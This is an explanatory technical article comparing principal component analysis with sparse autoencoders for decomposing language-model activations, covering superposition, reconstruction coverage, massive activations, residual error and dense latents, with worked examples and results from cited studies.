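# Coverage and legibility in decompositions of neural network activations: PCA compared with sparse dictionaries

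## What is being decomposed, and how do PCA and sparse dictionaries do it?

A neural network stores its intermediate results as vectors, or lists of numbers. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every layer, holds one vector per token, called an activation. The activation contains what the model has computed so far about the token and its context, but its numbers are unlabeled. To find out what the model has computed, researchers try to write the activation as a sum of simpler parts, called components, and study them one at a time.

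The two main ways to decompose a neural network's activations are principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse dictionary methods, chiefly the sparse autoencoder (SAE). PCA can account for an activation completely, but a typical principal component responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Sparse dictionary methods give components that people can often name, but they leave part of the activation out.

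### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so that after layer ℓ the stream holds

h_ℓ = h₀ + (the outputs of all attention layers and MLPs up to ℓ),

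where h₀ is the vector that the model first looks up for the token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

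The linearity has an awkward consequence. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and end up with a model that behaves identically and has entirely different coordinates. Coordinate 17 of the residual stream therefore has no special claim to mean anything. The hidden layer inside an MLP is different, because its nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so makes the individual coordinates, the neurons, special. Even there, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In both places the researcher has to find informative directions, and every method discussed here does so by fitting the same formula:

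x ≈ b + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ.

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed offset, the directions v are the same for all inputs, and the coefficients c vary by input. The methods differ in their constraints on the directions and coefficients. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) compares several of them this way: PCA requires the directions to be perpendicular, while K-means clustering requires exactly one coefficient to equal 1 and the rest to be 0.

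### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from a large sample of activations with mean x̄ and covariance matrix C. The first principal component is the unit vector u that makes uᵀCu, the variance of the sample along u, as large as possible. The second maximises the same quantity among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on down. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the outcome as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The solutions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix,

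C uₖ = λₖ uₖ,

and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along uₖ. The same sample always gives the same components, up to their sign and up to ties between equal eigenvalues.

Keeping the first r components gives the reconstruction

x̂ = x̄ + Σₖ₌₁ʳ [uₖ · (x − x̄)] uₖ.

By Pythagoras, the squared length of x − x̄ equals the squared length of the part kept plus that of the part dropped. The directions that keep the most variance therefore also leave the smallest squared error. The share of variance left out is (λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d), where d is the dimension of the activation.

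When r = d, the sum returns every activation exactly, including activations that were not in the sample. Full PCA therefore has complete coverage, and only a truncated PCA can lose anything. Any d perpendicular directions also give complete coverage, including the raw coordinates and d directions picked at random. PCA also orders its directions so that, for each r, no other r-dimensional subspace through the mean loses less of the sample's variance than the one spanned by the first r directions.

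PCA's objective does not refer to meaning, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points to two mismatches. Much of the information of interest appears only in particular contexts, so variance over the whole sample is a poor guide to it. The properties a network represents may also correlate or overlap, whereas principal components must be perpendicular.

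### Superposition, or why the dictionary is larger than the space

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d properties, perpendicular axes cannot give each property its own axis. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. "Feature" here means a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", rather than whatever a decomposition returns.

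The idea is plausible because the number of almost perpendicular directions, with every pairwise cosine below some small ε, grows exponentially with the dimension. These directions can still overlap slightly, so when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up some of it. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

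Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than a layer has dimensions. They generated synthetic features of varying importance, each zero with a set probability, and trained a network to pass five of them through a two-dimensional layer and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

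The comparison with a purely linear network matters most for PCA. Take away the final nonlinearity, a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero), and superposition never appeared at any level of sparsity. The loss of the linear network behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ its direction. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, and for a linear network that makes it never worthwhile to store more features than dimensions. With the ReLU in place, an overlap with a negative sign costs nothing when only one feature is active, since the ReLU deletes the spurious negative reading.

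It is less certain how far this applies to large language models, where Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that some neurons respond to unrelated things, but this has other possible causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest one in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. A successful sparse dictionary isn't conclusive evidence either, because dictionary methods can recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Using an oversized dictionary therefore rests on a reasonable but uncertain assumption about how models store features.

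### Sparse autoencoders

When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions give the same activation, so a further rule is needed to select one. Sparse dictionary methods select a combination with few nonzero coefficients, assuming that a corpus may involve a vast number of concepts but any one token involves only a few.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions and the coefficients together. An encoder turns the activation into m coefficients, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an activation:

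z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each of the m entries is a latent. Latent j has a direction, which is column j of W_dec, and an activation zⱼ, which is never negative. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such networks on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models with residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They tied the encoder and decoder together, so that one matrix was the transpose of the other, and minimised

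‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but small changes to the weights rarely change that number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The directions must keep unit length because the network could otherwise lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking them all and lengthening the directions to compensate.

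The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Even when an activation is exactly one latent's direction at strength 1, the loss, (1 − z)² + αz, is smallest at z = 1 − α/2. The TopK variant avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), for example, uses TopK autoencoders with k = 64 and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Among other variants, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so some tokens can have more than others.

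Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that PCA minimises the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. A sparse autoencoder adds a nonlinearity, a sparsity rule and a dictionary that may have more entries than the activations have dimensions. Classical sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each vector, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes them in a single pass. This makes the method feasible on the very large samples needed for language models, but the coefficients may not be the best available.

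### Coverage and legibility

Coverage is how much a decomposition accounts for, and there are two things it might account for. Coverage of the activation concerns the vector itself. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E stands for the average over inputs. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the mean scores 1. Coverage of the computation concerns what the model does with the vector. To measure it, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the model run on, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. That rise is the replacement loss. The two kinds of coverage need not agree, because the later layers may depend heavily on a direction that carries little variance, or hardly at all on one that carries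 a lot.

Legibility is how well a person or a language model can say what a component stands for and predict when it is active. The definition requires both because a plausible description of a few examples is easy to write and is of little use if it fails on new text. The automated interpretability score that Cunningham and colleagues adopted tests both. A language model describes a component from passages that activate it, then, in a separate prompt, uses only that description to predict the component's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

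Coverage is a property of the whole decomposition, and legibility of each component. A component can be perfectly legible without matching any feature of the model, as the following example shows.

### Three features in a plane

Take a two-dimensional activation space and three features with unit directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Exactly one feature fires on 80% of inputs, and two fire together on the other 20%, always with strength 1. The three single features are equally likely, and so are the three pairs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with a similar picture, three colours stored in two dimensions, and Shi and colleagues analyse this same triangle.

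The three directions sum to zero, so f₁ + f₂ = −f₃. A pair of features therefore also produces a vector of length 1, pointing opposite the absent feature, and the six possible activations are the vertices of a regular hexagon. Their mean is zero, their total variance is 1, and the variance along any direction is 1/2.

Every direction explains the same share of the variance, so any of them can be the first PCA component, and we take the horizontal axis. One component then leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, and two leave none. A score of +0.5 on the horizontal component means that feature 1 has fired along with one of the others, and −0.5 means that feature 2 or feature 3 has fired alone. On the vertical component, +0.87 means that feature 2 is present and feature 3 absent, while 0 means that both are present or neither is. The two scores together determine which features fired, but neither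 component on its own has a description as simple as "feature 2 is present". Rotating the axes does not help, because two axes cannot line up with three features.

A dictionary fixed at the three true directions, with one active latent allowed per input, reconstructs the single-feature inputs exactly. For f₁ + f₂, the best reconstruction uses one of the two latents at strength 0.5, which leaves 75% of the squared length unexplained. Since these inputs make up a fifth of the total and all activations have the same length, 15% goes unexplained overall. Each latent has one meaning, but the dictionary represents a two-feature input with only one of its features, at half strength.

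If coefficients could be negative, f₃ at −1 would rebuild f₁ + f₂ perfectly with a single latent, and anyone reading the result would name the one feature that had not fired. Sparsity also matters. A ReLU encoder that sets latent j to ⅔(1 + fⱼ · x) rebuilds all six activations exactly, but when feature 1 fires alone, it turns on all three latents, at 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Their L1 penalty is twice that of the correct coefficients, 1, 0 and 0.

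Allowing up to two active latents, with the best coefficients, reduces the error to zero and uses 1.2 latents per input on average. A trained encoder might not find those coefficients. If its weights are the three feature directions and it has no offset, it returns 0.5 and 0.5 for a pair of active features whose true coefficients are both 1. This leaves 25% of each such input unexplained, and 5% overall. No single-layer ReLU encoder recovers the right coefficients for every input. The latent for feature 1 would have to give the same value whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is also active, so its weights would have to be orthogonal to both of those directions. Since those two directions span the plane, the weights would have to be zero, and the latent could not respond to feature 1 either.

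The example also makes the task easier by supplying the true directions, which a real autoencoder has to learn by minimising error. With one active latent allowed, rotating all three latents about 7 degrees the same way, each towards a neighbouring pair, lowers the unexplained share from 15% to 13.9%, so slightly wrong features give a better reconstruction here.

### Active components, dictionary size and rank

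If the dictionary has six latents, one for each corner of the hexagon, it rebuilds each activation exactly with a single active latent. Each latent is also legible, but three of them stand for combinations such as "features 1 and 2 together", which the model represents as two separate features. The extra coverage comes entirely from the larger dictionary.

| Decomposition | Active per input | Dictionary size | Rank | Variance unexplained |
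|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principal component | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two principal components | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Three true directions, one latent active | 1 | 3 | 2 | 15% |
| Three true directions, up to two active | 1.2 on average | 3 | 2 | 0% |
| Six directions, one latent active | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0% |

Three numbers describe the size of a decomposition. The number of components active per input, whose average is known as L0, is how many a person must read to understand one activation. The dictionary size is the number of components that somebody must label. The rank is the dimension of the space that the reconstructions span. In PCA, one number sets all three, because keeping r components gives r directions to label, a rank of r and, on almost any input, r nonzero scores. In a sparse autoencoder the three can differ, because only k of the m latents in the dictionary are active on each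 input, and the rank can reach the full d however small k is.

This is why the number of components is an unreliable basis for comparison. One principal component and one active latent each supply a single coefficient, yet in the example the latent leaves 15% unreconstructed and the principal component leaves 50%, because the choice of latent also carries information. Delisle and Tan address this by comparing autoencoders that have 64 active latents with two versions of PCA, one that always keeps the same 64 components and one that picks 64 for each token. The autoencoders reconstruct more than either version, but they also choose from a dictionary several times larger than any PCA can have. Matching on rank instead automatically favours PCA, since it has no reconstruction error at full rank.

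Some older methods fall between PCA and sparse dictionaries. Independent component analysis rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions. As Liu and Han describe in *ICA Lens* (2026), it then rotates the axes until the scores along them look as unlike a bell curve as possible. This favours selective directions but still gives at most d of them. Non-negative matrix factorisation builds each vector by adding parts that cannot cancel each other. Because activations contain negative numbers, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses a relaxed form on MLP activations, in which the coefficients must be non-negative but the directions can contain negative numbers.

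## How much of the activations does each method reconstruct, and what is left out?

PCA reconstructs an activation completely only if it keeps every component, which in a large model means thousands of numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs much more of the activation than PCA does when both use the same small number of active components. It still misses a sizeable part, and researchers only partly understand what that part contains.

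### Sixty-four coefficients each

Delisle and Tan compared the two methods on nine language models, from Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B (nine billion). They ran each model on Wikipedia articles, recorded the residual stream at a middle layer and allowed each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for all tokens, adaptive PCA uses the 64 with the largest squared scores for each token, and the TopK autoencoders use 64 entries per token from their larger dictionaries.

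Each score is the share of variance outside the first principal component that a method leaves unexplained. The first component is excluded because it is so large in most of these models that it would hide the differences between the methods.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-70M | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Pythia-160M | 44% | 30% | 15% |
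| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

These activations come from the training text, but the autoencoders do almost as well on new articles. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the error rises from 24.7% to 25.5%.

Adaptive PCA helps explain the gap. Because principal components are perpendicular, dropping one adds exactly its squared score to the squared error, so the 64 largest scores are the best 64 to keep. On GPT-2, choosing components separately for each token lowers PCA's error from 54% to 36%. The further drop to 14% must come from the dictionary, which has more directions that need not be perpendicular and are fitted for sparse use. The comparison slightly favours PCA, since the autoencoder has to rebuild the first principal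 component with its 64 coefficients and PCA does not.

A larger dictionary improves little on PCA unless its directions are trained. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Tessera, a set of vectors that summarise Earth-observation data pixel by pixel. With 16 active components, PCA left 48% of the variance unexplained, a dictionary with frozen directions left 47%, and one with trained directions left 8.4%. Comparing the two dictionaries isolates the effect of training the directions, although these vectors do not come from a language model.

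### How many components PCA needs to catch up

PCA has no error when it keeps every component, so as components are added it must eventually reconstruct more than any imperfect autoencoder. Delisle and Tan tested PCA only at 64 components, so they did not measure the number of components at which this happens, but their figures put bounds on it.

In GPT-2's residual stream, PCA needs between 121 and 585 components after the first to match the autoencoder. The stream has 768 dimensions, so 767 components remain after the first. The next 64 explain 45.5% of the remaining variance, an average of 0.71% each, and PCA has to explain another 40.3% to match the autoencoder. Because PCA sorts components by variance, no later component can explain more than that average, so PCA needs at least 57 more. It needs the most if the last 703 components all explain equal variance, in which case it takes 521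 of them. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, gives a range of 157 to 2,660.

Dense methods therefore cover more, but only if the reader examines roughly two to forty times as many numbers per token. The autoencoder can also cover more by using more active latents. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, Delisle and Tan found that 32, 64 and 128 active latents left 18%, 15% and 11% unexplained. Unlike PCA's error, this error isn't guaranteed to reach zero as more latents are used.

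### One direction can hold nearly all the variance

In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component carries between 69% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, a known property of transformers in which a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Early MLP layers write these values, and later attention layers direct much of their attention to those tokens. Training produces the effect. In Pythia-160M, the first component's share climbs from 5% at the input to 93% after the fourth layer, while in untrained copies it never rises much above 5%. Only about 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B are responsible.

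This distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. Let v be the dominant direction, w its share of the total variance V, and e = x − x̂ the reconstruction error. The part of e along v is perpendicular to the rest, so their squared lengths add:

E‖e‖² = E(v · e)² + E‖e_rest‖².

The variance along v is wV, and the variance in all other directions is (1 − w)V. Write FVU_v and FVU_rest for the unexplained fractions of these two parts. The first term on the right is then wV · FVU_v and the second is (1 − w)V · FVU_rest. Dividing by V gives

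FVU = w · FVU_v + (1 − w) · FVU_rest.

Autoencoders rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, and less than 0.3% of their total error lies along it. Dropping the first term leaves

FVU_rest / FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w).

The ordinary score therefore understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 1/(1 − w), and the measured ratios match this formula to within 0.2%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888% and the factor is about 890. Its autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The first principal component alone would score 99.89%, so on this measure a dictionary of 14,336 latents looks barely better than a single number per token.

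The next table shows the gap for all nine models on new text. Its last column gives the error after the correction described below.

| Model | Variance on first component | Total unexplained | Unexplained elsewhere | Elsewhere, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
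| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

How much this matters for a published score depends on which tokens the evaluation includes and how it scales their activations. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. OpenAI's public autoencoders for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length. The error outside the first component is 1.03 times the total error in that rescaled space and 10.9 times the total error in the original space.

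*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still reports the total variance explained for a suite of autoencoders trained on Qwen3 models. Going from 80 to 160 active latents barely changed this score, but it improved the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. A dominant direction would have this effect on the score, and Delisle and Tan found one with 75% to 99.7% of the variance in the base version of Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family.

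### Taking the dominant direction out

Massive activations also damage the dictionary. Take any direction u perpendicular to v, any angle θ below 90 degrees, and two latents with directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

The two latents sum to 2 cos θ · v, so at equal strength they reconstruct v exactly, whatever u and θ are. A TopK autoencoder's training loss doesn't favor one such pair over another, or over a single latent pointing along v. In practice the autoencoder uses many latents partly aligned with v, whose components perpendicular to v cancel. On massive-activation tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents overlap noticeably with v, which leaves almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

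Each training run also produces a different set of these latents. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero raises the model's next-token loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Four other models showed much the same pattern. The unstable latents rank high because removing one breaks the cancellation and leaves a large sideways error. An L1 penalty largely prevents the problem because the pair above needs a total strength of 1/cos θ to rebuild a unit of v, so a single aligned latent incurs the smallest penalty.

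Their main fix, which they call bypass, leaves the sparsity rule unchanged. They subtract the part of each activation along v, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the removed part back to the reconstruction. The result is a hybrid of one principal component and a sparse dictionary. The component has to be added back because the model depends on it. Fixing it at its average value raises Qwen-2.5-7B's next-token loss from 2.6 to 8.4.

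Bypass makes the important latents far more reproducible. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurs in another run rises from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Coverage improves less evenly, with error outside the dominant direction falling by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1–5% in the other eight models. Qwen probably gains most because its standard autoencoder uses about 27 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction even for ordinary tokens, compared with 3 in GPT-2. Some of the improvement comes from having a 65th coefficient. When the total is kept at 64, with 63 latents plus the principal component, Qwen retains nearly all of the gain and three other models retain 68–80%.

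Bypass has other limits. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of latents recur in another run, with or without bypass. In Pythia-1.4B's last layer, where the first component holds 11% of the variance, bypass doesn't improve reproducibility. With bypass, automated interpretability scores for the most important latents rise in the most affected models but fall in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The first component also isn't very informative. In Pythia-1.4B, its score correlates with the length of the activation at above 0.999, so it mostly marks which tokens have massive activations.

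### What the remaining error contains

After the correction, between 11% and 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction is still missing. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) showed that much of this missing variance is predictable, so it is not all random noise.

One study ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on 300 long passages and measured the reconstruction error of public autoencoders for these models, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. For each autoencoder, it fitted two linear regressions on about 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The first uses a fitted vector a to predict the squared length of the error as a · x, where x is the activation, and explains 70% to 95% of the variation. The second uses a fitted matrix B to predict the error vector itself as Bx,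 and explains 15% to 72% of the variation, depending on the autoencoder. The study summarizes these results by saying that a linear function of the activation can predict over 90% of the error's length and about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the second figure averages the scores of separate coordinates, so "half" need not mean half of the total squared error.

Sparse features that the autoencoder missed would make the length of its error predictable from the activation x. Suppose that the error is a sum of perpendicular features yᵢ of unit length, each absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ, and that the features the autoencoder did learn are perpendicular to these. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. The dot product of x with the vector a = Σ sᵢyᵢ, taken over all the missed features, equals this sum. Real features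 overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate.

Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5 between Bx and x. If the autoencoder were simply rebuilding every activation a little too weakly, Bx would be a scaled copy of x and the cosine would be close to 1.

The predictable and unpredictable parts respond differently to a larger dictionary. At the middle layers, with the number of active latents held constant, the predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows and the unpredictable part stays about the same size. (At other layers the unpredictable part shrinks somewhat too.) For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total follows the curve

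FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317),

where m is the number of latents. The curve gives 31% unexplained for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. It would never fall below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries anyone measured.

Larger autoencoders also mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones, although their error is lower across tokens. Engels and colleagues predicted most of the variation in a larger autoencoder's squared error by multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error on each token by one constant. Researchers could use a small autoencoder's errors to forecast where a larger one will do badly before they train it.

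To test whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small if the predictable part consists of unlearned features and the unpredictable part mostly does not. Both parts also harm the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

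A dense linear map can, by construction, restore the predictable part. Engels and colleagues suggest giving autoencoders a small dense channel beside the sparse one. Bypass is a one-dimensional channel of this kind. A wider channel would improve coverage, but its contents would be as hard to read as principal components.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders already contain something like a dense channel, because a minority of their latents are active on a large share of tokens. Developers have often treated these latents as training accidents and added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are accidents, counting a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

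When the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B was deleted from the activations, a new autoencoder trained on what was left learned very few dense latents. When the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary latents was deleted instead, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The model's activations therefore contain something that makes autoencoders learn dense latents.

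Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two latents, one for each sign. Together, the pair acts like one principal component, whose score can take either sign. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents don't lie mainly within the top five components, so the dense part of the dictionary doesn't simply reproduce PCA.

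Sun and colleagues worked out what some dense latents encode. In early layers, many track how far the token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, or whether it is a content word such as a noun or verb. Near the output, some raise or lower the probability of all next tokens that begin with a given letter. Others lie along directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing one such pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more confident. We would expect information of this kind to be dense, since every token has a position and every prediction has a level of confidence.

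A group of latents in the middle layers is harder to describe because their meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions, a language model acting as judge could usually tell which of the two topics the output had moved towards, provided it saw examples from the same passage. Only 2% to 5% of its verdicts were "unclear" in that case, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. No fixed description of such a latent would predict its activity on new text, so it fails the test of legibility even though it affects what the model writes.

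These categories cover less than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be blends of sparse features, and others may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own directions. Dense latents also use up a good part of the sparsity budget. Layer 25 has about a hundred, each active on at least a tenth of tokens, so on average at least ten are active per token.

### Four explanations of the error

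The reconstruction error could come from rare features that the dictionary has not learned, dense structure that no sparse code captures well, features that occupy several dimensions, or imperfect fitting. Engels and colleagues describe it as the sum of unlearned features, a dense part, and an error that the autoencoder introduces through slightly wrong directions and coefficients. To test whether their regressions can separate these terms, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error. The method did not work as expected on activations built from random directions, so the separation depends on how features are arranged in real models.

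**Rare features.** The best evidence that dictionaries miss some features is that the predictable error shrinks as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features occurred much more often than others, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

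The training text matters for the same reason. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoder, with 14,336 latents trained on Wikipedia, leaves 22% of the variance outside the first component unexplained on Wikipedia text. A public Gemma Scope autoencoder, with nine times as many latents and about as many active, leaves 27%. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations treat special tokens differently, but it suggests that a general dictionary lacks directions that one trained on narrower text has room to include. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) builds domain-specific autoencoders on the hypothesis that unlearned linear features cause much of the error.

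However, rare features are unlikely to account for all of the missing variance. A feature present on one token in a million contributes a millionth of its squared strength to the average error, so it would take very many of them to make up a fifth of the variance. Rare features matter more for whether a dictionary can miss a dangerous concept than for how much variance it explains overall.

**Dense structure.** Models carry some dense information, such as position and confidence. A dictionary limited to about 60 active latents must use some of them to represent this information or leave it out. In a control that Shi and colleagues report, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise. Doubling the dictionary reduced the error on noise by under 3%, compared with about 16% on GPT-2's activations. If each activation contains a noise-like part, larger dictionaries would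 barely reconstruct more of it, and the error would level off as observed. Dense structure is therefore a plausible cause of the floor, but "dense" here covers anything that doesn't fit in a few linear directions, and nobody has isolated this part in a real model.

**Multi-dimensional features.** Some concepts occupy more than one direction. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year around circles, and Shi and colleagues list these among the cases where one-dimensional latents fit poorly. Suppose that a feature can take any angle on a circle and that the dictionary covers it with N evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. An activation at angle θ from the nearest direction leaves sin²θ of its squared length unexplained. Averaged over the circle, this comes to

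1/2 − (N / 4π) · sin(2π / N),

which is 8.7% for 6 directions, 2.3% for 12 and 0.6% for 24. Two principal components would represent the same circle perfectly. The dictionary therefore pays for curvature mainly in extra latents, and a large enough dictionary can make the error as small as it likes. This explanation accounts better for slow progress than for a permanent floor. Methods that use whole subspaces as their components try to avoid this cost.

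In Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass removed a third of the error without adding any latents, which shows that poor fitting can matter a great deal. The encoder may also contribute to the error, because it computes the coefficients in one pass and may choose them badly. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best coefficients and kept the dictionary unchanged, the total error fell by only 3% to 5%, and the unpredictable part barely changed.

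They also found that the reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the real activations. This may be leftover shrinkage, but a best-fitting reconstruction that misses 20% of the squared length would also be about 10% too short, because it is perpendicular to its own error.

Unlucky training runs don't explain the error either. Over five runs on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders shared fewer than half their latents, yet their errors outside the first component were all close to 13.9%. This consistency suggests that the sparsity budget, the dictionary size or the training method limits reconstruction. The activations themselves can't be the limit, because PCA with all its components reconstructs them exactly.

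## Does reconstructing more variance mean explaining more of the computation?

Reconstructing more variance doesn't necessarily mean explaining more of the computation. Even with only two neurons, a direction can carry most of the variance and have no effect on later layers.

Suppose an MLP computes |x| using two neurons, a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x), and the next layer uses only their sum. Let x be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first principal component lies along the difference between the neurons, which equals x, and carries 91% of the variance. The second lies along their sum, |x|, and carries the other 9%. Keeping only the first component makes the output 1.5 for every input, while keeping only the second gives exactly the right output despite explaining far less of the variance.

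### What a score of 97% can hide

The usual measure of coverage of the computation is the replacement loss. A model's loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a large text and measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), this gives

replacement loss = L_rec − L_intact,

where L_intact is the loss of the unmodified model and L_rec its loss with the reconstruction in place. Many papers report a normalised version called loss recovered. It needs a third measurement, L_abl, the loss after the researchers destroy the activation, often by setting it to zero:

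loss recovered = (L_abl − L_rec) / (L_abl − L_intact).

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

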